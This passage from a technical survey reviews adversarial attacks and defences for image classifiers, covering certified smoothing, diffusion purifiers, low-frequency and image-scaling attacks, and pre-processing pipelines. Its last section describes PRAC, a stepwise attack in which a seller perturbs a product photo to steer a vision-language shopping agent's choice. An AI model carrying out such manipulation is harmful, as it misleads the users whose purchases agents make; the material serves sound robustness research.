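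The certificate is valid even if the denoiser can't resist attacks, because the denoiser is only needed to raise p by making noisy pictures recognisable. As with HGD, training D to preserve the classifier's response worked better than training it to match pixels. Salman and colleagues came close to Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy only when they could use the classifier's internals to train the denoiser.

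Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so they didn't need to train anything. They chose the diffusion step whose noise level matched σ, scaled the picture to suit it, and had the model estimate all the noise at once. One estimate takes much less compute than a chain of denoising steps, which matters when every certificate needs 10,000 runs. On ImageNet, they certified 71% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best result and 30 above denoised smoothing.

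More denoising steps don't necessarily give better certificates. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out that extra random steps make the classifier's answers vary more for the same initial noise. Taking five votes instead of one for each noisy image increased certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the most likely answer more frequent, which helps on images the classifier usually gets right and hurts on the others.

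Hedayatnia and colleagues look at the error that remains after a single denoising step. If ε is the true noise and ε̂ the model's estimate, the classifier receives

D(x + σε) = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the estimate therefore reaches the classifier, multiplied by σ. Carlini and colleagues had already improved their results by training the classifier on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and use a gradient step to find noise that causes an especially damaging error, then train the classifier on the result. This resembles adversarial training, but the search changes the noise rather than the photograph. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 gives these certified accuracies:

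| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv, adversarial training without a denoiser | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, existing classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
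| Carlini and colleagues, retrained classifier | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The new method leads by 2.7 and 3.8 points at the two larger radii, but SmoothAdv, which needs no denoiser, does better at 0.25. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 images, so sampling error alone is about 2 points. Their ImageNet results are even less precise because they used only 100 images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 74%, compared with 68% for Carlini and colleagues' retrained version, and at 3.0 it was 29%, compared with 22%. The method also loses considerable accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier labels only 75.2% of them correctly.

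### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ budget

A certified radius of 0.32 might seem much larger than the usual ℓ∞ budget, since 8/255 is only 0.031. But ℓ2 adds up the changes to all the values, while ℓ∞ looks only at the largest one. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is

‖δ‖₂ = ε · √d

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than five times the certified radius. These perturbations are the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, and PGD tends towards them because each round moves every value up or down by a full step.

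To find the largest ℓ∞ budget that the certificate covers, divide 0.32 by 55.4. The result is 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. For a change that affects fewer values, the certificate allows more per value:

| Values changed, all by the same amount | Largest change that the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82 brightness steps |
| 27 (a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in all colours) | 16 brightness steps |
| 3,072 (the whole image) | 1.5 brightness steps |

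More samples would not close the gap. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.74 requires the classifier to be wrong on fewer than about two in a trillion noisy copies, and confirming this would take about four trillion runs per image. At σ = 1, being right on 96% of noisy copies would be enough for the same radius, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the full range from black to white.

The converted radius is smaller for larger pictures because d is larger. An ImageNet picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the radius of 0.5 at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy covers a uniform change of less than a third of one brightness step, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. The certificate is still useful against an attacker who alters a few values slightly, but it can't replace a test at 4/255.

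The calculation also applies to DiffPure, which adds noise before denoising, so a majority vote over many DiffPure runs is a smoothed classifier. At its usual setting on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 41 brightness steps on an image scaled by 0.95, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. Even if all 10,000 runs gave the right answer, the certified radius would be about 0.54, enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 2.5/255. The proof does not cover any robustness DiffPure has at 8/255.

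Kassis and colleagues object to certificates on similar grounds. They consider the sampling to require too much computation for practical use, and note that an imperceptible change can still exceed the certified radius. For instance, brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 20 steps is a change of length 4.3, over 13 times the radius in the example.

### Smooth changes without a norm limit

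Most attacks treat each pixel separately, so the values of neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions. Kassis and colleagues argue that a purifier's noise easily hides such changes, and that enlarging them soon makes the image look unnatural. A low-frequency change varies slowly from pixel to pixel, as shading does. An attacker can make such a change larger before people notice, and a denoiser trained on natural pictures is less likely to remove it.

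Their attack limits how different the picture looks rather than the size of the change. It measures this difference with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, and keeps it within 0.05. The attack is adapted from UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from images.

1. Add an adjustable perturbation δ to the photograph.
2. Pass the result through a chain of smoothing filters. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but here every pixel has its own set of weights for averaging its neighbourhood.
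3. Run the filtered picture through the purifier and classifier many times, and compute the gradient with respect to both δ and the filter weights.
4. Adjust both to make the correct label less likely, with a penalty if the LPIPS distance is above the limit.
5. Repeat, and discard any result that is still above the limit.

If F stands for the chain of filters, the attack minimises

P(correct label | F(x + δ)) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

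where the first term is the average over the purifier's random runs and c sets the weight of the penalty.

Kassis and colleagues tested the attack against a majority vote, the strongest version of the defence in their study. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0% with all three classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128 draws, it fell to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. DiffPure with the second classifier had kept 39.45% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, using a vote over ten draws. GDMP kept at most 0.39% accuracy, or one image out of 256, in any of the low-frequency tests.

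The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the low-frequency attack isn't confined to the 8/255 ball. They show that a vote's protection against coordinated pixel changes doesn't extend to smooth ones. Not every test outside the usual norms would have revealed this weakness. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv, an older benchmark that also has no norm limit, could not defeat the vote without visibly damaging the pictures.

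The main uncertainty is whether an LPIPS limit of 0.05 keeps the changes unnoticeable. Kassis and colleagues take the threshold from earlier work and treat it as a guarantee, but *Keep It Real*, the 2025 paper on image compression, describes LPIPS and similar measures as poor matches for human perception. A study asking people to judge the attacked pictures would settle the question more directly.

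### A purifier that seems to survive

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, also found that the low-frequency attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% with standard purifiers, including a version of DiffPure and a single-step denoiser. Carlini and colleagues also use single-step denoising for their certificates, but this result doesn't contradict those certificates because the attack isn't confined to the certified radius.

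TARO, their own purifier, doesn't run a diffusion process from start to finish. It adjusts the upload in 20 small steps. At each step, the diffusion model denoises the current picture from a high noise level, which gives a coarse estimate u_c, and from a lower one, which gives a finer estimate u_f. TARO then moves the picture towards the target

u = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

The target is the coarse estimate when γ = 0 and the fine estimate when γ = 1. Wesego and Rooshenas mostly use a γ of 1.4, which exaggerates the difference between them. A variant called TARO-2-AA adds a second network, trained on attacked images to model adversarial perturbations.

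TARO-2-AA kept 90.10% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, which Wesego and Rooshenas aimed at TARO-2-AA itself, with 100 rounds and 20 draws per gradient. In a separate test with pictures built to fool DiffPure, it scored 94.7%. Although the first attack targeted the defence directly, that doesn't establish that the attack had good gradients.

TARO is hard to attack because each of its steps uses a gradient, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. The same is true of the energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues tested. Common software leaves out the second derivatives by default, which turns the attack into BPDA with the identity stand-in.

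Wesego and Rooshenas show the effect on two versions of CLIPure, another purifier that works by optimisation. Including the second derivatives reduced the versions' robust accuracies from the published 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0% in both cases.

They don't specify how they computed gradients through TARO in the low-frequency test. Their main PGD tests use a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient, which can greatly affect the measured robustness. The basic version, TARO-2, scored 88.27% at 8/255 with the approximation, but 71.09% in a smaller test where AutoAttack used gradients through all the purification steps. TARO-2-AA scored 87.50% in that smaller test. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of random purifiers, so PGD with full gradients might lower both AutoAttack scores.

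The low-frequency result itself gives some reason for doubt. The attack that sharply reduced DiffPure's accuracy lowered TARO-2-AA's only from about 92.6% on clean images to 90.10%, a smaller drop than ordinary PGD caused. Either the design removes smooth changes unusually well or the attack failed to find an effective direction. The test used 64 images and averaged the results of three trials. Until someone repeats it with exact gradients, 90.10% is only an upper bound on accuracy under this kind of attack, and we don't know how close it is to the true figure.

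### Realistic compression

Image compression can serve as a purifier because it discards detail and then rebuilds the picture. JPEG does this with fixed wave patterns, while newer methods use trained networks. Some of these networks are trained for low distortion, meaning a result close to the original pixel by pixel, and others for realism, meaning a result that looks like a natural photograph. If compression has removed the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a low-distortion network may leave a blur, while a realistic one generates plausible leaves.

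*Keep It Real* tests how realism affects robustness on ImageNet. Two of its networks, CRDR and MRIC, have a realism setting, so realism can be varied without changing the network. The attacks include PGD with true gradients, BPDA with the identity stand-in, BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression, and an attack that computes gradients at a different realism setting from the defence's. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under the strongest attack tried on each.

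| Compression | Clean accuracy | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% |

More realistic compression made both networks harder to attack. The paper offers two reasons. Unrealistic compression leaves artefacts that the classifier never saw in training, and these can act like a perturbation. Realistic compression avoids them, and the details it invents hide the attacker's pattern. The perturbation also had to follow the picture's structure, mainly the edges of objects, instead of spreading evenly.

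Part of high realism's advantage may come from better pictures, since it also raises clean accuracy. But this can't explain all of the advantage, because at 4/255 CRDR keeps 56% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 35% with low realism.

The sizes of these scores are less reliable than their order. The PGD attacks in the table ran for only ten rounds. On a sample of 5,000 images, increasing the rounds from ten to 400 reduced CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 from 36.10% to 19.22% with high realism, and from 16.24% to 7.68% with low realism. After ten rounds, the paper finds CRDR about as robust as DiffPure with a tiny fraction of the computation, but the comparison would look different with CRDR's score after 400 rounds.

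*Keep It Real* argues that obfuscated gradients don't explain the effect of realism. CRDR's accuracy falls almost to zero when the budget is large, and its loss is no more irregular at high realism than at low. Attacks also usually worked better with true gradients than with stand-ins, but not always. Against high-realism CRDR at 8/255, gradients computed at a lower realism setting left 21.18% accuracy, compared with 23.92% for the true ones, and at 16/255 the imitation network did better still. The paper accepts that some obfuscation remains.

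The true gradient was misleading for Hyperprior, another network in the study. At 8/255, PGD with true gradients left 78.72% accuracy, practically the same as without an attack, while an attack using the imitation network reduced it to 0.02%. Replacing the true gradient with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, which means the gradient contained no useful information.

Like the trained denoisers and diffusion purifiers discussed earlier, realistic compression didn't help classifiers that were already robust. *Keep It Real* tested CRDR as a pre-processing step for 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and CRDR lowered the accuracy of all 11, with and without an attack. For the most robust model at 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 70.66% to 66.76%.

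All these tests use ℓ∞ perturbations. Compression is designed to keep large-scale content, including smooth changes, so the results give little reason to expect protection against a low-frequency attack. A realistic output does not prove safety either, because in the attacked examples the invented details changed while the picture still looked natural.

### What a score in one norm implies for another

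An attack that succeeds within one set of allowed changes also succeeds within any larger set that contains it, and a proof of robustness for a set also covers every smaller set inside it. If changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 fools the classifier, the classifier also fails under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, because the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.43. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 also holds for an ℓ∞ budget of about 1.5/255.

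Nothing carries over between the two standard CIFAR-10 budgets, because neither set contains the other. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 127 steps in a single value, which 8/255 in ℓ∞ forbids. The ℓ∞ budget allows a change of length 1.74, which the ℓ2 budget forbids. A purifier can do well under one and badly under the other, as Wesego and Rooshenas's results for CIFAR-10 suggest:

| Purifier | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ2 at 0.5 |
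|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.25% | 82.11% |
| TARO-2, γ = 1.5 | 87.04% | 69.33% |
| TARO-2, γ = 2.0 | 79.68% | 72.91% |
| TARO-2, γ = 1.5, with a consistency penalty | 87.82% | 89.05% |

DiffPure does better under ℓ2 attacks, and the basic TARO-2 does better under ℓ∞ attacks. One budget being easier to defend wouldn't explain this, because both purifiers should then do better under it. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 attacks produce smoother changes, which the coarse estimate doesn't fully correct. But their gradients for TARO were approximate, so the reversal might shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

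The best settings also differ by norm. Increasing γ from 1.5 to 2.0 raises TARO-2's ℓ2 score but lowers its ℓ∞ score. The consistency penalty, which discourages disagreement between the coarse and fine estimates, gives good results in both norms, but Wesego and Rooshenas recommend it mainly because of the poor ℓ2 scores. The operator of the panda service has to choose these settings before the attacker chooses a kind of change. High scores under the two budgets used for tuning are therefore weak evidence of robustness to a third kind of change.

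## What changes when the attacker can reach only the start of the pipeline?

The person uploading the panda photograph controls only the file, which goes through several ordinary steps before it reaches the classifier. Even if these steps aren't meant as defences, they can cancel a perturbation, pass it on unchanged, or turn a change that nobody notices into a different picture. Most of the scores so far come from tests that skip these steps and measure the perturbation budget just before the denoiser or the classifier.

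### From the upload to the classifier

Suppose the photograph is 1,024 pixels on each side and the classifier expects 224. A typical service processes it as follows.

1. Decode the file into whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than one brightness step.
2. Resize the picture to 256 by 256 pixels.
3. Crop it to the central 224 by 224, which discards about 23% of the resized picture.
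4. Normalise it by subtracting a fixed average from each value and dividing by a fixed spread.
5. Run the classifier.

A budget set at the upload limits the change before step 1, while one set at the model's input limits it after step 4. If the attacker changes a corner pixel by 8 levels, the change is 8 at the upload and zero at the model. If normalisation divides by 0.25, a change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.125 at the model, even though the picture looks the same.

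The effect of resizing depends on the norm. Each pixel in the small picture is a weighted sum w·x of pixels in the large one. To change that sum by d, the smallest possible change in ℓ2 is

δ = d · w / ‖w‖², which has length d / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single pixel, so its only weight is 1 and the length is d. A mean of k pixels has k weights of 1/k, so the length is d√k. When a service goes straight from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, each small pixel stands for about 21 large ones. The table shows what an attacker needs to change every value at the model by 8 steps.

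| How resizing computes each pixel | Pixels the attacker must change | Change to each of them | ℓ2 length at the upload, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one pixel | 1 in 21 | 8 steps | 1 |
| Mean of four pixels | 4 in 21 | 8 steps | 2 |
| Mean of all 21 pixels | all | 8 steps | 4.6 |

An attacker who knows the resizing method can carry out the same attack at either end of the pipeline under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but not under a fixed ℓ2 budget. A service could therefore raise its measured ℓ2 robustness without changing the classifier, by accepting larger photographs and averaging their pixels down to the classifier's input size.

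### Query-based attacks through unknown pre-processing

An attacker outside the service usually doesn't know which preprocessing steps it uses. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine processing, particularly image compression, can significantly weaken adversarial examples. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect in attacks on an ImageNet classifier. Their attacker sees only the final label, sends 5,000 queries per image, and looks for the uploaded image that causes an error at the smallest ℓ2 distance from the original, so a larger distance means a weaker attack. The table gives average distances for HopSkipJump, an attack that sends many slightly noisy copies of a picture and uses their labels to estimate which direction of change leads to an error.

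| Pre-processing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a trained denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

The SwinIR test used smaller pictures, so its distances aren't comparable with the other rows.

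Sitawarin and colleagues' headline figure is a sevenfold loss of effectiveness, from a distance of 3.7 to 28.5, for nearest-neighbour resizing with the attack's default settings. Tuning the attack reduced the distance to the 16.5 in the table, about 4.6 times the distance without pre-processing.

This factor is almost exactly 1,024 divided by 224, which is how much the ℓ2 length of evenly spread noise grows when the picture's sides grow from 224 to 1,024 pixels. Both distances correspond to a typical change of about 2.4 brightness steps per value, so the unaware attack doesn't, on average, make the photograph noisier per pixel than an attack on the bare classifier. But it also adds noise to the 20 pixels out of 21 that the service never reads. This wasted noise adds a lot to the distance in ℓ2, the only norm that Sitawarin and colleagues used, but it might matter very little to an attacker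 with an ℓ∞ budget.

An attacker who knows how the service crops and resizes can bypass both steps:

1. Shrink the photograph exactly as the service would.
2. Run an ordinary attack by uploading pictures of the final size. The service's resizing leaves them unchanged, so every query reaches the classifier directly.
3. Compute the smallest change to the full-size photograph that produces the successful picture after shrinking, using the formula for δ.

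With nearest-neighbour resizing, this restores almost all of the attack's strength. With bilinear resizing, each small pixel is a weighted mean of four large ones, so the formula predicts a distance between one and two times that of the bare classifier. The measured ratio is 1.7.

An attacker can't bypass rounding and JPEG in this way. Instead, the attacker applies a copy of the step to each noisy picture before sending it, so the noise contains only changes that survive the step. Like BPDA, the attack then passes its estimated gradient back through a differentiable approximation of the step. With JPEG, the aware attack needed a smaller change than on the classifier alone, possibly because compression had already moved some pictures closer to being misclassified.

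To use these attacks, the attacker first has to find out which pre-processing the service uses. Sitawarin and colleagues use about 40 queries to find two pictures that differ by one in a single pixel value but get different labels. Almost any further change will give both pictures the same label. The attacker then guesses a pre-processing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both pictures in ways that this step would erase. If the guess is right, neither label can change, but if it is wrong, at least one probably will.

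Tests of this method used classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It took about 49 queries on average to identify a common resizing setting, 52 for a crop and 70 for a JPEG quality. Identifying an arbitrary size between 200 and 800 pixels took 632. These counts are small compared with the 5,000 queries used per attacked image, and the attacker has to identify the setting only once per service. But the method can find only pre-processing steps on the attacker's list of guesses.

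Knowing the pre-processing helps an attacker less when a service combines several steps. In a targeted attack on the bare classifier, the average distance was 19.1. With resizing, cropping and JPEG in sequence, it was 283.1 for an attacker unaware of the pre-processing and 153.7 for one who knew it. Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that aware attacks recover their full strength holds for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but not for this chain, which is closer to what real services do. The remaining gap may be due more to the limits of this attack than to any lasting protection.

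### Image-scaling attacks

An attacker can also use the pixels that a service ignores to hide a second picture. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side reads only 50,176 of the 1,048,576 pixels, or about one in 21. The attacker can set those pixels to the colours of a gibbon and leave the rest of a panda photograph alone. People see a panda with faint specks in the full-size image, but resizing it produces a picture of a gibbon.

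Xiao and colleagues described such image-scaling attacks in 2019, and a 2020 study by Quiring and others traced their cause to the unequal use of pixels. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. With S for the original photograph, T for the picture the classifier should receive and Δ for the change, the attacker solves:

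minimise ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ε is the permitted error in the shrunken picture, and S + Δ must stay within the valid range of pixel values.

If the two animals' pixels differ by 100 steps on average, the attacker changes one pixel in 21 by about 100 steps. From a distance, neighbouring pixels blend together and the average shift is less than 5 steps. But the change measures at least 100 steps in ℓ∞, so a test limited to 8/255 would exclude it, even if the tester attacked the whole pipeline from the upload.

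The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size but nothing about the classifier. Adversarial training can't help, because the resized image is a picture of a gibbon and the classifier labels it correctly. The same attack can hide changes to training data, such as a small mark that teaches a model to give a chosen answer whenever the mark appears.

Bilinear and bicubic resizing, which use 4 and 16 input pixels for each output pixel, are also vulnerable in the widely used libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow. When the picture shrinks by an odd whole number, both libraries in effect read only one pixel per block. An attacker who can choose the size of the upload could therefore make the photograph 1,120 pixels wide, which is five times 224. In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported that image scaling is a weakness in deployed AI systems.

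The usual remedy is anti-aliasing, which averages the large picture before sampling it. Area scaling, for example, gives every pixel in a block the same weight. Changing one of every 21 pixels by 100 steps then shifts the result by less than 5 steps. To produce the gibbon, the attacker would have to change the whole block, which people would notice. Another option is to keep the vulnerable scaling method but first replace each pixel it will read with a value computed from the neighbouring pixels.

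Neither remedy stops ordinary adversarial examples. If the attacker raises all 21 pixels in a block by 8 steps, their mean also rises by 8. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* presents a black-box attack that targets the resizing, any scaling defence and the classifier together, and finds most existing scaling defences ineffective against it. Area scaling is also slower than the vulnerable methods, and an operator using someone else's closed system may be unable to change how it resizes images.

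An operator could instead try to detect the attack. Changing pixels at regular intervals leaves peaks at predictable places in the picture's frequency spectrum. Quiring and colleagues used 585 attacked and 585 clean photographs, half to set thresholds and half for testing. By looking for these peaks, they identified attacks on the whole picture with 100% accuracy. When the attacker changed only a small area, the best frequency method had an average accuracy of 89.8%. But the frequency methods failed against attackers who adapted to them, while methods that compare the pixels directly did better.

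### Cameras and microphones

With a camera, the attacker may control only what is in front of the lens. Most colour sensors measure one colour at each point. The camera then computes the other two from neighbouring points, reduces noise, adjusts the brightness and usually compresses the result. A budget in brightness steps therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the scene. For example, a common brightness curve raises the light level to the power 1/2.2. If the attacker adds light equal to 1% of the sensor's maximum, a point at 1% changes by about 12 steps, but a point at 50% changes by less than 2.

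This processing can act as a defence because it blurs fine patterns and because sensor noise changes with every shot. An attacker can also target the processing. If they know the camera, they can include a model of it in the search and use EOT to average over distance, lighting and noise. Stripes finer than the sensor can resolve may appear in the picture as broad bands, much as happens in image scaling.

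*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari et al., 2021) describes how an attacker might target a system that identifies speakers by voice. The attacker could alter the sound in the air, the digital recording, the features computed from it, or the model's input, which is often a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. Access to a late stage is sometimes realistic. If a phone computes the spectrogram and sends it to a server, a malicious app can change the spectrogram directly.

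An attacker who changes the spectrogram directly may leave traces that no real sound would produce. The Fourier transform of a recording has two halves that mirror each other, and some systems keep both in the spectrogram. FGSM and PGD change the halves independently, which breaks the symmetry. Travers and colleagues detected all such attacks in their tests with one line of code. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but needs a larger perturbation and more computation.

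Audio pre-processing can also reveal a hidden message, as image scaling does. Travers and colleagues discuss an earlier attack that covers a spoken command with noise. People hear only the noise, but the system's filter removes it and passes the command to the model. They suggest converting the filtered spectrogram back into sound so a person can listen to it, but they didn't test this.

The paper also questions whether an attack has to be inaudible. Someone impersonating a bank customer needs a recording that could plausibly come from a noisy phone line, even if it sounds different from the original. An attack hidden in a song doesn't meet this requirement, and people with minimal training recognised one such attack as abnormal 93.7% of the time. The paper's own attack satisfied both human listeners and checks within the pipeline in the white-box setting, but was less effective when the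 attacker didn't know the intermediate steps.

### Face recognition

A face-recognition system uses a detector to find the face, then crops, aligns and resizes that region before a network turns it into a list of numbers. If two lists are similar enough, the system treats the faces as the same person's. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that prevent a match, which people might use to protect their privacy. The attacker knew the recognition network but not always the detector or the resizing method. The tests used three attacks with budgets of 8 or 12 steps on 3,000 photographs of 300 people.

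All three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when the attacker used the same detector as the system. With a different detector, the success rate of one attack, LowKey, fell as low as 22%. Other combinations lowered success much less. LowKey built for the MTCNN detector still succeeded 98% of the time with YOLO, which draws similar boxes, and 66% of the time with OpenCV's detector.

A weaker perturbation is only part of the reason for the drop to 22%. When Croft and colleagues built LowKey for the detector Centerface, the attack succeeded 22% of the time against the system with OpenCV's detector and 80% of the time against the one with Dlib's, although the average similarity between attacked and original pictures was almost the same (0.71 and 0.72). The two systems used different thresholds for a match, which probably explains much of the difference in success rates.

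Changing the resizing method had little effect on most attacks, but the position of the crop mattered even when the attacker knew the detector. The perturbation shifted the detected box slightly, so the network received a different crop from the one the attack was optimized for. With LowKey, this weakened the attack, raising the average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. The main tests reused the box from the original photograph, so they may overstate how well the attacks would work against a real system.

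Croft and colleagues improved the attacks by averaging the loss over five detectors and four random resizings, much like EOT. This raised LowKey's success against OpenCV's detector from 66% to 90%. But the attacker took the five detectors from the same software collection as the target's detector, so the result doesn't show how well the method works against an unfamiliar detector.

### False failures in a particle accelerator's pipeline

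A test that ignores pre-processing can also make a system look far less robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Bent crystals steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber, but only at a precise angle. To find that angle, operators rotate a crystal while two sensors record particle losses. A neural network classifies each window (a stretch of the recording) to help the operators recognise when the crystal is aligned. Fink and colleagues use attacks to search for the most harmful noise that the sensors could plausibly produce, not to model a human attacker.

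The pipeline normalises each sensor's values in a window so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 entries. Both steps restrict what the network can receive. Suppose a window contains only the values 2, 4 and 6, which become −1, 0 and 1. An attack on the network's input might change −1 to −0.9, but then the mean is no longer 0, so no sensor readings could produce this input. Normalising it again gives about −0.98, −0.04 and 1.02, which removes most of the change. An attacker who controls only the sensor readings also can't alter the added zeros.

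Fink and colleagues ran PGD on 296 test windows with two standard packages, Foolbox and ART. The network labelled 93.9% of the unaltered windows correctly. Their threat model allows noise of up to 0.10 standard deviations shared by both sensors, plus up to 0.02 that can differ between them. They count a window as robust if the attack fails to change the network's label, whether or not that label was correct. The table compares the score reported by the attack software with the score after they checked each altered window in the real pipeline.

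| What the attack took into account | Software | Reported by the software | After the pipeline check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, padding and the structure of the noise | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| The same | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| The same, but with normalisation fixed at its original values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| The same, but ignoring the padding | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Uniform limit on the network's input, with padding and normalisation restored | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
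| Uniform limit on the network's input, with neither restored | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the software reported that the attack succeeded on about nine windows in ten, but most of these successes were impossible inputs or stopped working in the real pipeline. Checking removes such false successes but can't find real ones that the attack missed, so the 76.7% isn't the system's true robustness. This is clearest in the row with ignored padding, where the attack put effort into entries it couldn't really change. As a result, the software's figure was too low, and the score after the check was 8 points higher than under the attack that respected the padding.

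In the Foolbox scores after the check, both attacks with a uniform limit left lower robust accuracy than the attack that followed the threat model. A likely reason is that the check, as Fink and colleagues describe it, covers the padding and the total limit for each sensor, but not how much of the noise the sensors must share. The uniform attacks could change each sensor independently by up to 0.12, while the threat model allows only 0.02 of independent change.

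Building the pipeline into the attack also let Fink and colleagues measure the effect of further training on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice the budget. Accuracy on unaltered windows rose slightly, from 93.9% to 94.3%.

They then added a restriction that comes from starting at the sensor. The windows overlap, so noise in one reading appears in every window that contains that reading, and an attack can't choose new noise for each window. In a trial on one recording, they still found a single perturbation that changed the network's answer across a run of neighbouring windows from "channeling", the class for a well-aligned crystal, to "partial well", a shallower trapping effect that operators don't want.

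## Do denoisers protect AI agents that read web pages and photographs?

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. An agent built on one can look at a screenshot, decide what to do and click. If a user asks it to buy shoes, it may open an online shop and choose a product. A seller who uploads a product photo controls only that photo.

JPEG compression protects these agents well from attackers who don't expect it, but poorly otherwise. A diffusion purifier has done better, provided it processes the page at full resolution. But the main evidence comes from only 60 attacked pages, and each test covers a single decision.

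### One photo or a few words can decide the answer

An image classifier usually receives a small picture, much of which is evidence for its answer, while an agent receives a large page on which often only one of many elements matters. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* studies how this difference affects denoisers, using a test protocol called AgenticPure. Its agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with open weights. In one task, the agent sees a 960-by-540-pixel web-shop page with a search term and five products, each with a photo, price and rating, and has to pick the product that matches the search. In the other task, TextVQA, it answers questions about photographs that contain writing.

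The study blanked out single photos to find out what the shopping decision depends on. The agent was right 21.0% of the time without the photo of the requested product, about the same as guessing among five, and 93.5% of the time when a different product's photo was missing instead. The TextVQA answers depended on similarly small areas. An attack that changed only the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while an attack on an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images. The attack on the letters ran for longer, but it still succeeded on 50% of images with equal computation.

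On the shop pages, purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything except the photos reduced it by 0.8 percentage points. A purifier therefore can't preserve much accuracy by leaving the background unpurified, because the attacker changes the same pixels that the agent needs to see.

### A product photo that draws the agent's attention

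*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes PRAC, an attack that a seller could use. The seller may change each value in one product photo by up to 8/255, but doesn't know where on the page the photo will appear or which four products will appear next to it. The seller also can't aim for a click at particular coordinates, because the right coordinates depend on where the photo appears.

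PRAC instead targets attention, the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input when it produces a word. The attack maximises the average of

log( attention on the seller's photo / attention on the whole page )

It works as follows.

1. Write down the sentence that the model would produce if it chose the seller's product.
2. Paste the photo into each of the five positions on the page and measure the attention ratio while the model processes that sentence.
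3. Average the gradients over the five positions and change the photo slightly, staying within the budget.
4. Replace one of the competing products every 50 rounds, so that the attack doesn't depend on particular neighbours.
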